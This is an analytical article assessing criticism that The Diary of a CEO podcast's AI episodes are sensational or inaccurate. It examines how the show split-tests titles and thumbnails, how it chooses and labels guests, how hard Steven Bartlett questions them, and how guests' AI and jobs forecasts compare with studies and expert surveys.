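# Criticism of The Diary of a CEO's AI episodes as sensational or inaccurate

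## The podcast, its AI episodes and the complaints against them

*The Diary of a CEO* is a long-form interview podcast hosted by the British entrepreneur and investor Steven Bartlett. His media company, FlightStory, produces it and releases each episode as audio and as a YouTube video. Since 2023 the show has run many episodes on artificial intelligence, covering job losses, the conduct of AI companies and existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Critics accuse the show of packaging episodes in an alarming way, interviewing guests too softly and airing doubtful claims. Much of this criticism, including the best-documented part, concerns health episodes or Bartlett's work in general, so it may not apply to the AI episodes.

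### From a diary to a billion views

Bartlett released the first episode on 29 September 2017. At first he read from his own diary into a $100 microphone with a sock pulled over it, according to Sataua's *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone* (2026). For five episodes he talked about his own experience of business. His first guest, in the sixth episode, was Mark Stringer, who ran a web and design agency, according to the Wikipedia article *The Diary of a CEO*. The early episodes had around 40 listeners, many of them friends, according to *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), a FlightStory press release on Podnews. The podcast began releasing weekly full-length videos in 2020.

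The podcast then expanded well beyond business. Thred's *Has ‘Diary of a CEO’ flown too far to the right?*, a hostile commentary from early 2026, describes a shift to celebrity interviews and emotional and spiritual topics, then to health and wellness, and later to what its author considers increasingly conservative talk about men and women. Bartlett has also interviewed politicians, including Kamala Harris, JD Vance and, in an episode released in October 2026, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

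AI is one of several subjects the podcast covers. In November 2026 the five newest episodes on the Apple Podcasts page of The Diary Of A CEO featured a neurologist on dementia, a comedian, a political scientist on the war with Iran, a candidate for the US Senate and a naval historian. Although his episode was not mainly about AI, the Senate candidate, James Talarico, spent about 13 minutes on AI regulation, self-driving cars and the prospect of 30% unemployment.

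*The Diary of a CEO* had 21.3 million YouTube subscribers on 1 November 2026, up from about 14.2 million at the end of December 2025. That put it just ahead of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, and FlightStory announced that it was the most-subscribed podcast on YouTube's charts. By 13 November an Indian show, *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani*, had passed both, as Podnews reported in *Bartlett’s crown snatched* (2026). The latest figure for Bartlett's channel is 22.3 million, which Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026) takes from the Daily Beast.

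Subscriber counts don't measure viewing. YouTube's annual ranking, which counts only US watch time, put *The MeidasTouch Podcast* first and Rogan second. FlightStory's internal data show more than a billion views between January and October 2026, compared with about 399 million in the same months of 2025. (The press release gives two totals for almost the same period, 1.03 billion and 1.12 billion, both more than double the 2025 figure.) Those views include Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, so they are weak evidence of how many people sat through a two-hour interview. Estimates from the ranking firm Podscribe are a better guide to a typical episode. They put the average at 3.3 million downloads and views per episode in March 2026 and 4.4 million in July.

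Bartlett said in August 2021 that he made $1.2 million a year from the podcast. In October 2026 he forecast revenue of about $60 million for the show that year, out of about $90 million for his wider media business, Sataua reported. The money comes from brand partnerships, products his business makes, subscriptions, memberships and events. The 2026 figures are Bartlett's own forecasts, and his 2021 income may not be comparable with 2026 revenue, but the show has plainly become a substantial business whose earnings depend on attention. Bartlett argues that he protects the audience's trust at some cost, and says he refused a large distribution deal partly because it would have put 12 advertisements in the podcast, four times the present number.

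### The AI episodes

The main AI episodes up to August 2026 were these:

| Date | Guest | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Mo Gawdat | Technology business; former executive at Google X |
| 12 May 2025 | Amjad Masad, Bret Weinstein and Daniel Priestley (debate on AI agents) | Software; evolutionary biology; entrepreneurship and marketing |
| 16 June 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Computer science and cognitive psychology |
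| August 2025 | Mo Gawdat | As above |
| 4 September 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science, AI safety |
| December 2025 | Stuart Russell | Computer science, AI |
| December 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Computer science, deep learning |
| March 2026 | Karen Hao | Journalism on the AI industry |
| May 2026 | Scott Galloway | Marketing and business |
| June 2026 | Mo Gawdat | As above |
| June 2026 | John Lennox | Mathematics and Christian apologetics |
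| August 2026 | Ed Zitron | Technology commentary and public relations |

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among the most eminent AI researchers. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about the technology, and the show notes for *Godfather of AI*, a 2025 episode of The Diary of a CEO, give this as the reason to listen to him.

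Yampolskiy is also an academic specialist. The notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) credit him with more than 100 papers on the dangers of AI and with coining the term "AI safety" for research on keeping AI systems from doing harm. He also made one of the starkest predictions in these interviews, that AI and humanoid robots would replace 99% of work within five years. Fortune (2025) based an article on this forecast.

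Gawdat has appeared more often than anyone else on the list. He started as a systems engineer at IBM in Egypt and later spent seven and a half years at Microsoft. He joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets and became chief business officer of Google X, the company's innovation arm, according to the notes to The Diary of a CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023). He left in 2018 to campaign for human happiness. His experience inside the industry was mostly commercial, and he is not an AI researcher in the sense that Hinton is.

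Bartlett introduced Gawdat's first AI interview as "probably the most important podcast episode I have ever recorded" and warned listeners that it might upset them, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* He said he published it anyway because people needed to start a conversation in order to avoid a bad future. When Gawdat returned in August 2025, he called the idea that AI would create new jobs "100% crap" and predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better than most humans at everything, Fortune (2025) reported. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

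The May 2025 debate included no AI researcher. Masad founded and runs Replit, an online programming platform, so he knows AI tools from building and selling software. Weinstein is an evolutionary biologist and podcaster, and Priestley advises growing companies on innovation and marketing, according to the notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025). They talked for more than two and a half hours about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

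Lennox, an Oxford mathematician, spoke about AI as a Christian thinker. Foley (2026), in *5 highlights from John Lennox on 'Diary of a CEO'*, lists Christ and transhumanism, the project of using technology to remake human beings, among the topics. Galloway teaches marketing. These backgrounds don't disqualify them, since an economist or a theologian may have more to say about how unemployment affects people than a specialist in neural networks. But when a biologist and a Turing Award winner appear a month apart, the format does little to help listeners tell which of them has studied AI.

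Other guests distrust the AI industry's account of itself. Hao, who wrote a critical history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that AI companies use both the promise and the fear of superhuman machines to gather power. Zitron thinks that generative AI is a financial bubble and that its abilities are badly oversold. His interview is evidence against the claim that Bartlett books only guests who predict disaster. But the Hao and Zitron interviews date from 2026, while Gawdat's first warning aired in June 2023. Masad and Priestley offered some opposition in 2025, but they were optimistic about AI rather than doubtful of its power.

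### FlightStory's own use of AI

While Bartlett was interviewing people about the dangers of AI, his company was building products with it. In August 2025 he launched *100 CEOs*, an animated series about business figures such as Richard Branson and Elon Musk, narrated by an AI clone of his voice. According to People of Color in Tech's *Steven Bartlett’s New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone* (2025), Bartlett writes the initial scripts and AI does the rest of the production, with tools from Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft. The company is open about how it makes the series.

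Two months later Bartlett and his business partner, the engineer Rox C, launched Flightcast, a platform that hosts podcasts for other producers. Its AI features write titles, descriptions and chapter headings and cut clips for social media. Rox C said, in Drop Media's *Steven Bartlett launches podcast hosting platform* (2025), that they had taken "the tools that built The Diary of a CEO" and turned them into software for sale. This suggests that AI may have helped write the show's titles, which have drawn complaints, but the remark was promotional and does not establish that AI wrote the title of any particular episode.

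The show also uses AI to reach audiences abroad. Bartlett recorded the Zelenskyy interview with two human interpreters, and FlightStory then used AI voices to release it in more than 20 languages. Nearly a quarter of the channel's YouTube views in 2026 were on non-English audio tracks, so translation is a large part of the growth described above.

Bartlett's AI-animated children's series drew the loudest reaction. In *Bartlett’s AI show for kids adds yet more fuel to the ire* (*Independent*, May 2026), Rosseinsky described the response on Instagram. "Please never put all those words together ever again," one user begged, and another asked, "Can he just stop?" Rosseinsky called Bartlett one of the most divisive figures in British pop culture and wondered whether parents could stomach the programme. The commenters she quoted were tired of AI-made entertainment, Bartlett, or both. Their irritation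 is some evidence of his reputation, but it isn't evidence of whether Hinton's interview was fair.

Advertising is another link. In the autumn of 2026 the show's notes listed Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, as a sponsor of the dementia episode and of the one on Iran. Podnews noted that another podcaster, Bill Simmons, had dropped advertising for ChatGPT because his audience disliked it, and that listeners had criticised Ashley Flowers and Mel Robbins for promoting AI. The Grok sponsorship gives FlightStory a financial tie to a company that its guests may discuss, but does not show whether that tie has affected the questions they are asked. Neither of the two sponsored episodes was about AI.

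### Three complaints

Critics accuse the show of presenting its AI episodes in an alarming way, challenging guests too weakly and airing inaccurate claims. Each accusation needs a separate test, because how alarming a title is doesn't show whether the interview was careful or its claims were accurate.

Alarming presentation means that the title, the thumbnail (the still image and short text that advertise a video on YouTube) or Bartlett's framing makes AI sound more dangerous, or the danger more certain, than the guest claims or the evidence supports. In a 2024 investigation of health episodes, the BBC World Service accused the show of using clickbait titles. James Marriott of the *Times* complained of "unearned self-seriousness" in a review that *The Diary of a CEO* dates to 25 May 2023, a week before the Gawdat episode came out. The phrase would suit Bartlett's introduction to Gawdat well,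 but Marriott was judging the self-help show that existed at the time.

The columnist Byron Acohido, by contrast, was writing about an AI episode, a debate on AI agents that had passed ten million views when he watched it. He described Bartlett as "subtly steering the debate toward maximum tension". The criticism was mild, and in the same passage Acohido called Bartlett a skilled moderator and said that the conversation did not just repeat the usual hype.

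Critics say that Bartlett does too little to question or correct his guests' claims during interviews. The BBC made this point about a cardiologist who opposed COVID-19 vaccines. Brooke Ivey Johnson wrote in the *Metro* in January 2026 that Bartlett was amplifying misogynistic ideas "without sufficient challenge". Thred quotes the YouTuber Therese Lee, who listed things that guests had told Bartlett about women and added: "And Steven? He nods." These criticisms were about medicine or about men and women, not AI.

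Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong with the interviewing. In 2022, Sarah Manavis of the *New Statesman* made nearly the opposite objection, that Bartlett was "more interested in sharing his own thoughts than listening to hers" when he interviewed the influencer Molly-Mae Hague. Miranda Sawyer of the *Guardian* thought he acted superior in 2022, but a year later called him "a superb interviewer" with a flimsy format. These comments are about his style and don't address whether he asks an AI researcher where a number comes from.

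The charge of inaccuracy is that a guest says something false, or presents a disputed view as settled, and the show publishes it without correction or context. The main evidence again comes from the BBC's journalists, who checked medical statements against medical research. That method is harder to apply to AI, where the most striking statements are often forecasts. Nobody can judge whether Yampolskiy's 99% forecast is right before 2030, but critics can still ask what evidence he gave for it, how many of his colleagues agree, and whether Bartlett let the audience know. Statements about things that have already happened, such as an experiment or a round of layoffs, can be checked against the evidence in the usual way.

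## How titles and thumbnails present the AI interviews

Critics complain that the AI interviews are presented in an alarming way. Bartlett and his staff have talked openly about how they choose titles. They rely on split testing, which means showing different titles or thumbnails to different viewers and keeping the one that performs best.

### How the show picks a title

Grace Andrews, then the show's marketing director, gave the fullest account when the channel was nearing 4 million subscribers. It appears in Coconote's *Lecture on Podcast Marketing with Grace Andrews*. Bartlett added details at a podcasting conference in 2024, in an interview that became Podcast Business Journal's *Steven Bartlett*. Their accounts come from different years, but together they give roughly this order:

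1. Before the interview, researchers list 20 or 30 topics for the guest. The team runs the topics as thumbnails to see which ones interest people, and Andrews said the results could dictate what Bartlett leads with.
2. During the interview, Bartlett taps a trackpad under the table when the guest says something interesting. At first this flagged moments for the trailer editor. Later the team began turning the flagged sentences into Facebook adverts, with the best-performing ones as the adverts' titles and thumbnails, according to B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”*.
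3. Producers write 20 or 30 possible titles and keep only those that meet four criteria. Andrews didn't list the criteria, but she said a title should be broad enough to interest people and specific enough to make them feel they have to listen.
4. For a week before release, the team runs about 100 thumbnails as adverts, using three of the guest's or host's facial expressions, and compares how many people click and what each click costs.
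5. After release, staff watch the figures and look for things to change if the episode is doing worse than the last ten.

Bartlett says he wants to eliminate guesswork. He estimated that the team tests each episode in 400 ways, and said that an exclamation mark at the end of a title brings 0.2% more clicks. Changing thumbnails from green to red added 1.4%, according to the Business Insider article *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains*. If he means percentage points, even the smaller effect is not small, because an extra 0.2 points would bring a tenth more clicks to a title that 2% of viewers click.

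Georgie Holt, FlightStory's chief executive, has described using data for more than titles and thumbnails. In Net Influencer's *The Science Behind Virality*, she said the company follows data "to kill the guessing of any editorial, guest, or production decisions". One of its tools searches for people who outperform their peers when they talk about a given subject. Bartlett, though, told his 2024 audience that he follows his own curiosity, and that a host who pays too much attention to what listeners want will lose his way. That is hard to reconcile with testing topics on the public before the interview.

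None of these accounts gives test results for an AI episode, so nobody outside FlightStory can tell whether a calmer title for the Hinton or Bengio interview was tested and did worse, or was never tested.

### Why testing can favour fear

The split tests on the Facebook adverts measure clicks, so a frightening sentence may win whether or not it represents the interview well.

YouTube's own tool picks the version with the most watch time, not the most clicks. A channel enters up to three versions, and YouTube shows each one to a similar-sized group of viewers, as YouTube (2024) explained when it released the thumbnail test widely. The groups see their versions at the same time, and a test takes up to two weeks. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, the company prefers watch time because a good title should also keep people from wasting time on the wrong video. A misleading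 title ought to lose its viewers early and do badly.

That protection is only partial, because total watch time also depends on how many people click. In a hypothetical example, YouTube shows a calm title and an alarming one to 1,000 people each. The calm title gets 40 clicks and those viewers stay for 30 minutes on average, for a total of 1,200 minutes. The alarming title gets 60 clicks, but some viewers feel misled and the average falls to 22 minutes. The total is still higher, at 1,320 minutes. An alarming title increases total watch time whenever the extra clicks more than make up for the shorter average viewing time.

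The effect can also build from one episode to the next, because producers choose which versions to test and learn from past winners. If a version with "emergency" wins once, they have a reason to try the word again.

Matt Lakajev made the most direct criticism of this process. In *From credibility to clickbait*, Lee (2026) reported Lakajev's view that people look for danger first, then for something they recognise, then for novelty, before they have formed a thought. Lakajev said that if a team goes on testing forever, the result will "either be World War III or porn". According to him, the show used to offer "really wholesome conversations" but changed once a team began testing headlines. His example was an episode with Jiang Xueqin, a commentator on geopolitics. He said the packaging gave the impression that World War III had arrived, but Jiang was "not actually saying that".

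Lakajev was talking about an episode on war, not AI. He also founded Seven Figure Creators, which sells services to people who make online content, so he has a commercial interest in being seen as an expert on attention. He gave Lee no test results. Some support comes from Jake Thomas, a consultant on YouTube titles, whose figures appear in My Wife Quit Her Job's *The Secret To Growing A YouTube Channel Fast, Organically With Jake Thomas*. Thomas found curiosity in 50% of winning titles, negativity in 36% and deep desire in 13%. He also compared a video about settings to "turn off", which got 2 million views, with a "turn on" version that got 240,000. Thomas's figures are also marketing material, and a pair of view counts is weak evidence because YouTube's recommendations can magnify a small early lead.

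Testing titles and thumbnails is ordinary practice on YouTube, including among people who make serious videos about AI, so the important question is which versions a team is willing to test. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the staff of AI in Context, a video channel about AI, check their results almost continuously for the first few days and swap titles as well as thumbnails.

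The show's recent episodes suggest that its titles need not keep getting more alarming. Of the 20 full episodes that The Diary Of A CEO released between 21 September and 26 November 2026, nine had a question in the title and only six had an exclamation mark. The Zelenskyy interview had a sober title about leading Ukraine through war. But a question can also make a claim. "How Did Jensen Huang Fall For A Chinese Spy?", the title of an interview with two former intelligence operatives about the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, presupposes that there was a spy. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

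### Titles beside interviews

Lakajev's test is whether the guest actually says what appears in the title and thumbnail. He did not apply it to the AI episodes, but it works just as well on them, and the results are more mixed than his example suggests.

The title of Gawdat's June 2023 interview began with the words "EMERGENCY EPISODE", although Gawdat had objected to the word "emergency" in the interview itself. When Bartlett asked near the start whether this was an emergency, Gawdat answered, "I don't like the word," and added, "It is an urgency." He went on to warn that panicking and repeating the mistakes of COVID was probably the worst thing people could do.

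The title reflected real concern on Gawdat's part. In the same exchange, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he called AI a bigger challenge than climate change and said a point of no return was getting closer. He disagreed with the title about how people should react. The title also left out some of his views. He said killer machines out of science fiction were "not what I fear at all", because nearer risks worried him more, and he thought a utopia was possible and perhaps likely. The rest of the title described an "Ex-Google Officer" who "Finally Speaks Out" on the dangers of AI. "Finally" is misleading, since Gawdat had already written a book on the subject, *Scary Smart*, which Bartlett brought up during the conversation.

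The May 2025 debate on AI agents had "These Jobs Won't Exist In 24 Months!" in its title. About 42 minutes in, a speaker says that a job that is "as routine as it comes" will be "gone in the next couple of years". A machine-made list of quotations from the debate attributes the line to Priestley, though such tools can mix up speakers. The title's deadline is a fair paraphrase, but "These Jobs" drops the condition that the work be completely routine, which leaves viewers wondering whether their own jobs are included.

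The debate's title also leaves out half the argument. The Diary Of A CEO's chapter list includes "An Optimistic Take on the AI Era" and a section on business opportunities. The audio version's title is more frightening than the YouTube title given with a summary of the video, because it adds "Containment Has Failed".

The title of Tristan Harris's interview of 27 November 2025 matches its guest's views much better. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of digital products. The title of The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Expert* (2025) continues "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting!" According to the summary introducing the transcript in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris believes that the next two years are critical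 and that citizens must push back now. "Everything" is an exaggeration, but the time limit and the call to protest are both his. Yampolskiy's "only 5 jobs" title from that September was also hardly more extreme than his own 99% forecast.

The title of Bengio's December 2025 episode combined "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes" with "These Jobs Won't Exist In 24 Months!" The show had used the first sentence for Harris a few weeks earlier and the second for the debate in May. The wording did not originate with Bengio, though he may well have expressed similar worries, and reuse does not make it false. But viewers who see it next to the name of a Turing Award winner will naturally read it as his personal forecast. Stock phrases are more likely to mislead here than in any of the other AI titles, because Bengio's authority gives a two-year deadline more weight than a marketing adviser's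 would.

### Three "whistleblowers"

The show called Karen Hao a whistleblower in the title of her March 2026 interview and used the word again for Gawdat in June and Jeffrey Ladish in October. A whistleblower is normally someone who reveals wrongdoing at their current or former employer.

Hao is a journalist who investigated OpenAI from outside, and any secrets she published came from her reporting, so the term "whistleblower" doesn't fit her. The show's producers evidently know the difference. When they released a clip from the interview in October 2026, the notes called her an award-winning journalist and the title didn't use the word "whistleblower".

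Gawdat did work inside a large AI company, so the label fits him better. But he had left eight years before the interview and had been warning about AI in public for years. The label seems to add nothing to "former Google executive" except a suggestion that he has secrets to reveal.

Of the three, Ladish has the best claim to the description in his episode's title. He built security infrastructure at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and the episode's notes advertise material on "corporate secrecy". But the notes describe his current work as research on unexpected behaviour and hacking by AI models, and he runs Palisade Research, which does this work from outside the companies. The notes also call him an "AI safety expert", which is more accurate than the title.

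### A deadline that moves

Counted from the episode's release, the 24 months in the May 2025 title end in May 2027. Bengio's title uses the same phrase, but its 24 months end in December 2027, seven months later.

It is too early to call either title a failed prediction because neither date has passed. The titles don't strictly contradict each other, since the guests may have had different jobs in mind. Both are hard to check because neither names the jobs, and "won't exist" could mean that no one does the work or that employers have mostly stopped hiring for it. Without those details, people could disagree about whether a forecast was right if only one narrow occupation disappeared, or if a few people still worked in it.

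A countdown also becomes outdated, unlike a date. Someone who finds the May 2025 debate in December 2026 still reads "24 Months", although only about five remain. "By May 2027" would have given the same warning and let viewers hold the show accountable for it.

### The case for loud titles

Bartlett's defence is that a poor title wastes a good conversation. He asked his 2024 audience to imagine an unbelievable episode that millions of people never heard because nobody had tested the title or thumbnail, and he said he had seen a 1,900% difference in the number of people who clicked. This is a serious argument for the AI episodes, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell have spent years trying to get the public to listen to them, and a dull title would draw few people to a two-hour interview with a computer scientist.

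The show also gives some of its most dramatic titles to guests who don't think AI will take over. In August 2026 it titled an interview with the sceptic Zitron "AI Is The World's Greatest SCAM, And They All Know It!" According to the notes to The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), he calls generative AI a "con", so "scam" is fair to him, and a crash could wipe out the "ENTIRE economy". In November the show used the title "Are We Living Through The Biggest AI Bubble In History?" for an interview with Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008. Together, the show's AI episodes suggest that viewers will lose their jobs if AI works and may lose their savings if it doesn't. This looks like a preference for alarm in general, which weakens any suspicion that Bartlett is using titles to promote one view of AI.

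The defence works best for people who click and keep listening, since they can hear Gawdat object to "emergency". Bartlett said that using guests' best sentences raised the click-through rate on his adverts from between 1 and 2% to 20%, but even at the higher rate, four out of five people who see the advert don't click. They see only the title, so an accurate interview can't correct a misleading one for them.

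## Guests, questioning and accuracy in the AI interviews

The value of an AI interview depends on which guests the show invites and how hard Bartlett presses them. The transcripts are the best evidence of his questioning.

### Choosing and billing the guests

In January 2026 FlightStory hired Winnie Dunbar Nelson, a television producer who had worked on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* and helped create *Piers Morgan Uncensored*, to direct guests and research across its podcasts. In FlightStory's announcement (2026), Holt called guest strategy "a growth lever" and praised Nelson's editorial judgement. A profile of the show on Steven Bartlett's website (2026) claims a commitment to "intellectual diversity". Neither statement addresses what happens when these aims conflict, for instance when a marketing professor would draw more viewers than a labour economist. The AI episodes' titles and notes repeatedly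 mention job losses, yet none of the main AI guests is a labour economist.

Bartlett told Zitron in August 2026 that Zitron was the first person he had spoken to who thought generative AI was a con. Galloway had expressed a similar view in May, when he dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" as marketing hype, according to the notes to The Diary of a CEO's *Scott Galloway* (2026).

The show may have booked people at both extremes because it prefers confident guests. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski as saying that "you can't get too many podcast or TV appearances" by saying the market could go either way. Zalewski was talking about pundits in general, not Bartlett's bookings.

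The show's labels also blur differences in expertise. The notes to The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) call Gawdat an "AI Expert", and the title of the Harris interview begins with the same label. Gawdat says he wrote code well into his fifties, but he was only an onlooker at the event that, by his own account, made him decide to leave Google. He told Bartlett, according to The Singju Post's 2023 transcript, that Google X had robotic arms on the floor below his office that kept trying and failing to pick up children's toys. One Friday he saw an arm lift a yellow ball, and by Monday, he said, every arm could do it. The 2026 notes do also give Gawdat's actual job title, along with a link to pre-order his new book about AI.

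The show credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010. His employer's *Q&A* (University of Louisville, 2024) dates it to a 2011 publication, which Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) identifies as a conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. The show is probably a year out, which hardly matters. Whether he was first is harder to establish, because the university employs him, the foundation was giving him an award, and neither source shows that nobody had used the phrase before. His university also describes him as one of the first computer scientists to do formal research in the field, which is a better reason to listen to him than whether he coined the term.

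Weinstein had no comparable background when he joined the May 2025 debate on AI agents. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, found Weinstein's analysis of extinction risk shallow. Shapira, who takes that risk seriously himself, objected that a subject this grave needs someone who knows the arguments, not that the show frightens people. His criticism does not apply to the interviews with Hinton or Russell.

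### Where Bartlett pushes back

Bartlett challenged Gawdat in their August 2025 interview, which doesn't fit the accusation that he simply nods along. When Bartlett suggested that technology would create new jobs, Gawdat called this "absolute crap". "How can you be so sure?" Bartlett asked. Gawdat said he was not sure about anything, and Bartlett reminded him of what he had just said. Gawdat then restated his claim as a belief, according to the transcript of The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025).

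Bartlett then offered a historical counterexample, the Jevons paradox, though he couldn't remember its name. As steam engines came to use coal more efficiently, people found so many new uses for them that they burned more coal in total. He also mentioned his girlfriend's breathwork retreats, a business that might grow if people wanted more human contact. Gawdat asked how many such jobs there would be compared with accounting jobs, and who would pay for the retreats once the accountants were out of work. It was a real argument, and Bartlett's questions showed listeners that the "100% crap" line was an opinion.

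He was gentler with Hinton but raised the usual objections. People had feared the atomic bomb too, he said, "But we're still here." When he suggested that AI would create new jobs, Hinton described his niece, who answers complaints to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five with a chatbot, so the service needs a fifth as many people to answer the same number. Hinton added that healthcare might not lose jobs, because people would happily use five times as much of it, but he thought most work was different, according to The Diary Of A CEO's transcript.

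Hao said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had come to feel manipulated by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bartlett asked how she knew and whether she had ever spoken to Sutskever. She had interviewed him in 2019 and more than 250 people for her book, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff.

In the clip that opens The Diary of a CEO's *AI Whistleblower*, Bartlett also plays devil's advocate for the AI companies, saying that a civilisation that speeds up its research with AI could become the superior one. Hao replies that this is a prediction, and that the people making it, such as Musk and Altman, "profit enormously off of this myth". Their profit is a good reason for suspicion, though people can also profit from predictions that come true.

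Bartlett also challenged Zitron, saying that 88% of organisations regularly use AI and that about 95% of staff at his company use it every day. Bartlett said he struggled with the idea that nobody was using it. Zitron answered that people were using it, but partly because companies such as Google and Microsoft had pushed it into existing products. Bartlett's company sells AI tools, so it is not a neutral example.

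In most of these exchanges, Bartlett presents other people's views and lets the guest reply. This tests the guest's conclusions fairly well but does little to check their figures, which are the weakest part of the interviews.

### Large claims that pass

The 2023 Gawdat interview has the worst lapses. Gawdat said that AI systems had free will and were "definitely aware", and that he would dare say they felt emotions. Bartlett told listeners that sentience "means alive". It normally means the capacity to feel or experience, and a tree is alive but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. Bartlett didn't mention that scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, and went on to ask what artificial intelligence is.

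Later in the conversation Gawdat said that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155, that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than the version before it, and that another step like that would mean an IQ of 1,600. An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people, so multiplying it by ten is meaningless. Bartlett did not question the calculation and suggested that the machines were already smarter than 99.99% of the population. Gawdat agreed, then said almost immediately that ChatGPT was "actually not a very intelligent machine".

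By 2025 Bartlett was arguing more, but he still let evidence go unexamined. When Gawdat said he had "enough evidence to argue" that handing over fully to AI would be humanity's salvation, Bartlett next asked how long the dystopia before it would last. Gawdat also put the cost of the current US arsenal at $24 to $26 trillion, a figure he got from "a deep search with my AI Trixie", to support a theory that many wars are a way of getting rid of old weapons. Bartlett questioned whether lenders and arms makers could start a war without a president, but he didn't ask whether the AI's figure was right.

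Bartlett didn't press even Hinton on statistics. Hinton said that cyberattacks had increased "by about a factor of 12" between 2023 and 2024, probably because language models make phishing easier. Bartlett asked him to explain phishing for the audience, but didn't ask who had counted the attacks or what kinds they included. A few minutes later, Bartlett himself was talking about "an explosion" of them.

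Bartlett made the most troubling claim in that interview. He told Hinton about a lunch in London with a billionaire friend who knows the head of one of the world's biggest AI companies. According to the friend, the AI executive privately expects a dystopia in which people no longer work, and doesn't care about the harm. Bartlett concluded that the man was "lying publicly". Hinton said he was trying to work out "which of three people it is", and Bartlett confirmed it was one of the three.

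Viewers cannot check a private remark that reached them through two other people, and the accused man could not reply because Bartlett didn't name him. The hint also spread suspicion to two others. A newspaper would normally want a second source before printing something like this. Bartlett said the conversation had "haunted" him and was part of the reason he does so many AI episodes. That makes his concern sound sincere, but it also means an unverified story has helped shape the show's coverage.

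### Gawdat's dates

Only a few of the claims in these interviews are plainly wrong, including the IQ calculation. The show's notes to the Hinton episode also misrepresent what he said. Hinton said he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, but called this "just gut" and said nobody knows how to estimate it. The notes describe it as "a real 20% chance", omitting the lower figure and his uncertainty.

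Gawdat's forecasts are harder to judge. In June 2023 he said that GPT-5 could be a few months away and could be so far beyond Einstein that people would have no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and people could still understand it. The forecast was wrong, although he had hedged it with "could".

His better-known claim, that AI would redefine the world in "2025, 2026", is too vague to judge right or wrong. AI has advanced quickly. Luu, for example, describes a programming project that now takes minutes of human time and would probably have cost at least a million dollars before language models. But daily life has changed much less than "redefine" suggests.

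By his August 2025 interview, Gawdat was predicting a "clear slip" into dystopia in 2027, after early signs in 2024 and 2026. He began the interview by calling his own 2021 book "shockingly accurate". Bartlett could have asked then about the "2025, 2026" forecast Gawdat had made on the same show, but instead asked him what dystopia was.

The notes to his June 2026 episode contain a more precise forecast, that "30% of jobs will disappear by 2027". Read strictly, that leaves less than a month, or at most until the end of 2027. For comparison, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed in the worst year of the Great Depression.

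Recent studies have found nothing on that scale. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap is serious, but it concerns one age group in certain occupations. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

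Gawdat may be right that AI is hurting some workers, especially those early in their careers. But his forecast will come true only if the damage spreads across the whole economy within about a year.

Forecasters are also much more cautious than the show's boldest guests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Employers could cut many jobs well before then, and the panel answered in April and May, before several more months of rapid progress. Even so, Yampolskiy's 99% forecast is far from the middle of expert opinion.

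Whether Gawdat is right that AGI "has already arrived", a claim also in the June 2026 notes, depends as much on the definition of AGI as on what the machines can do. The claim is defensible under a loose definition but not a strict one. Hao had told Bartlett in March that OpenAI defined AGI differently for Congress, for customers and for Microsoft.

### The same test for a sceptic

Zitron told Bartlett that AI replacing all human jobs "just isn't happening, and there's no economic data to support it". He is right about all jobs, but the gap for young workers in the Stanford study is economic data that points to a smaller effect, which his answer leaves out.

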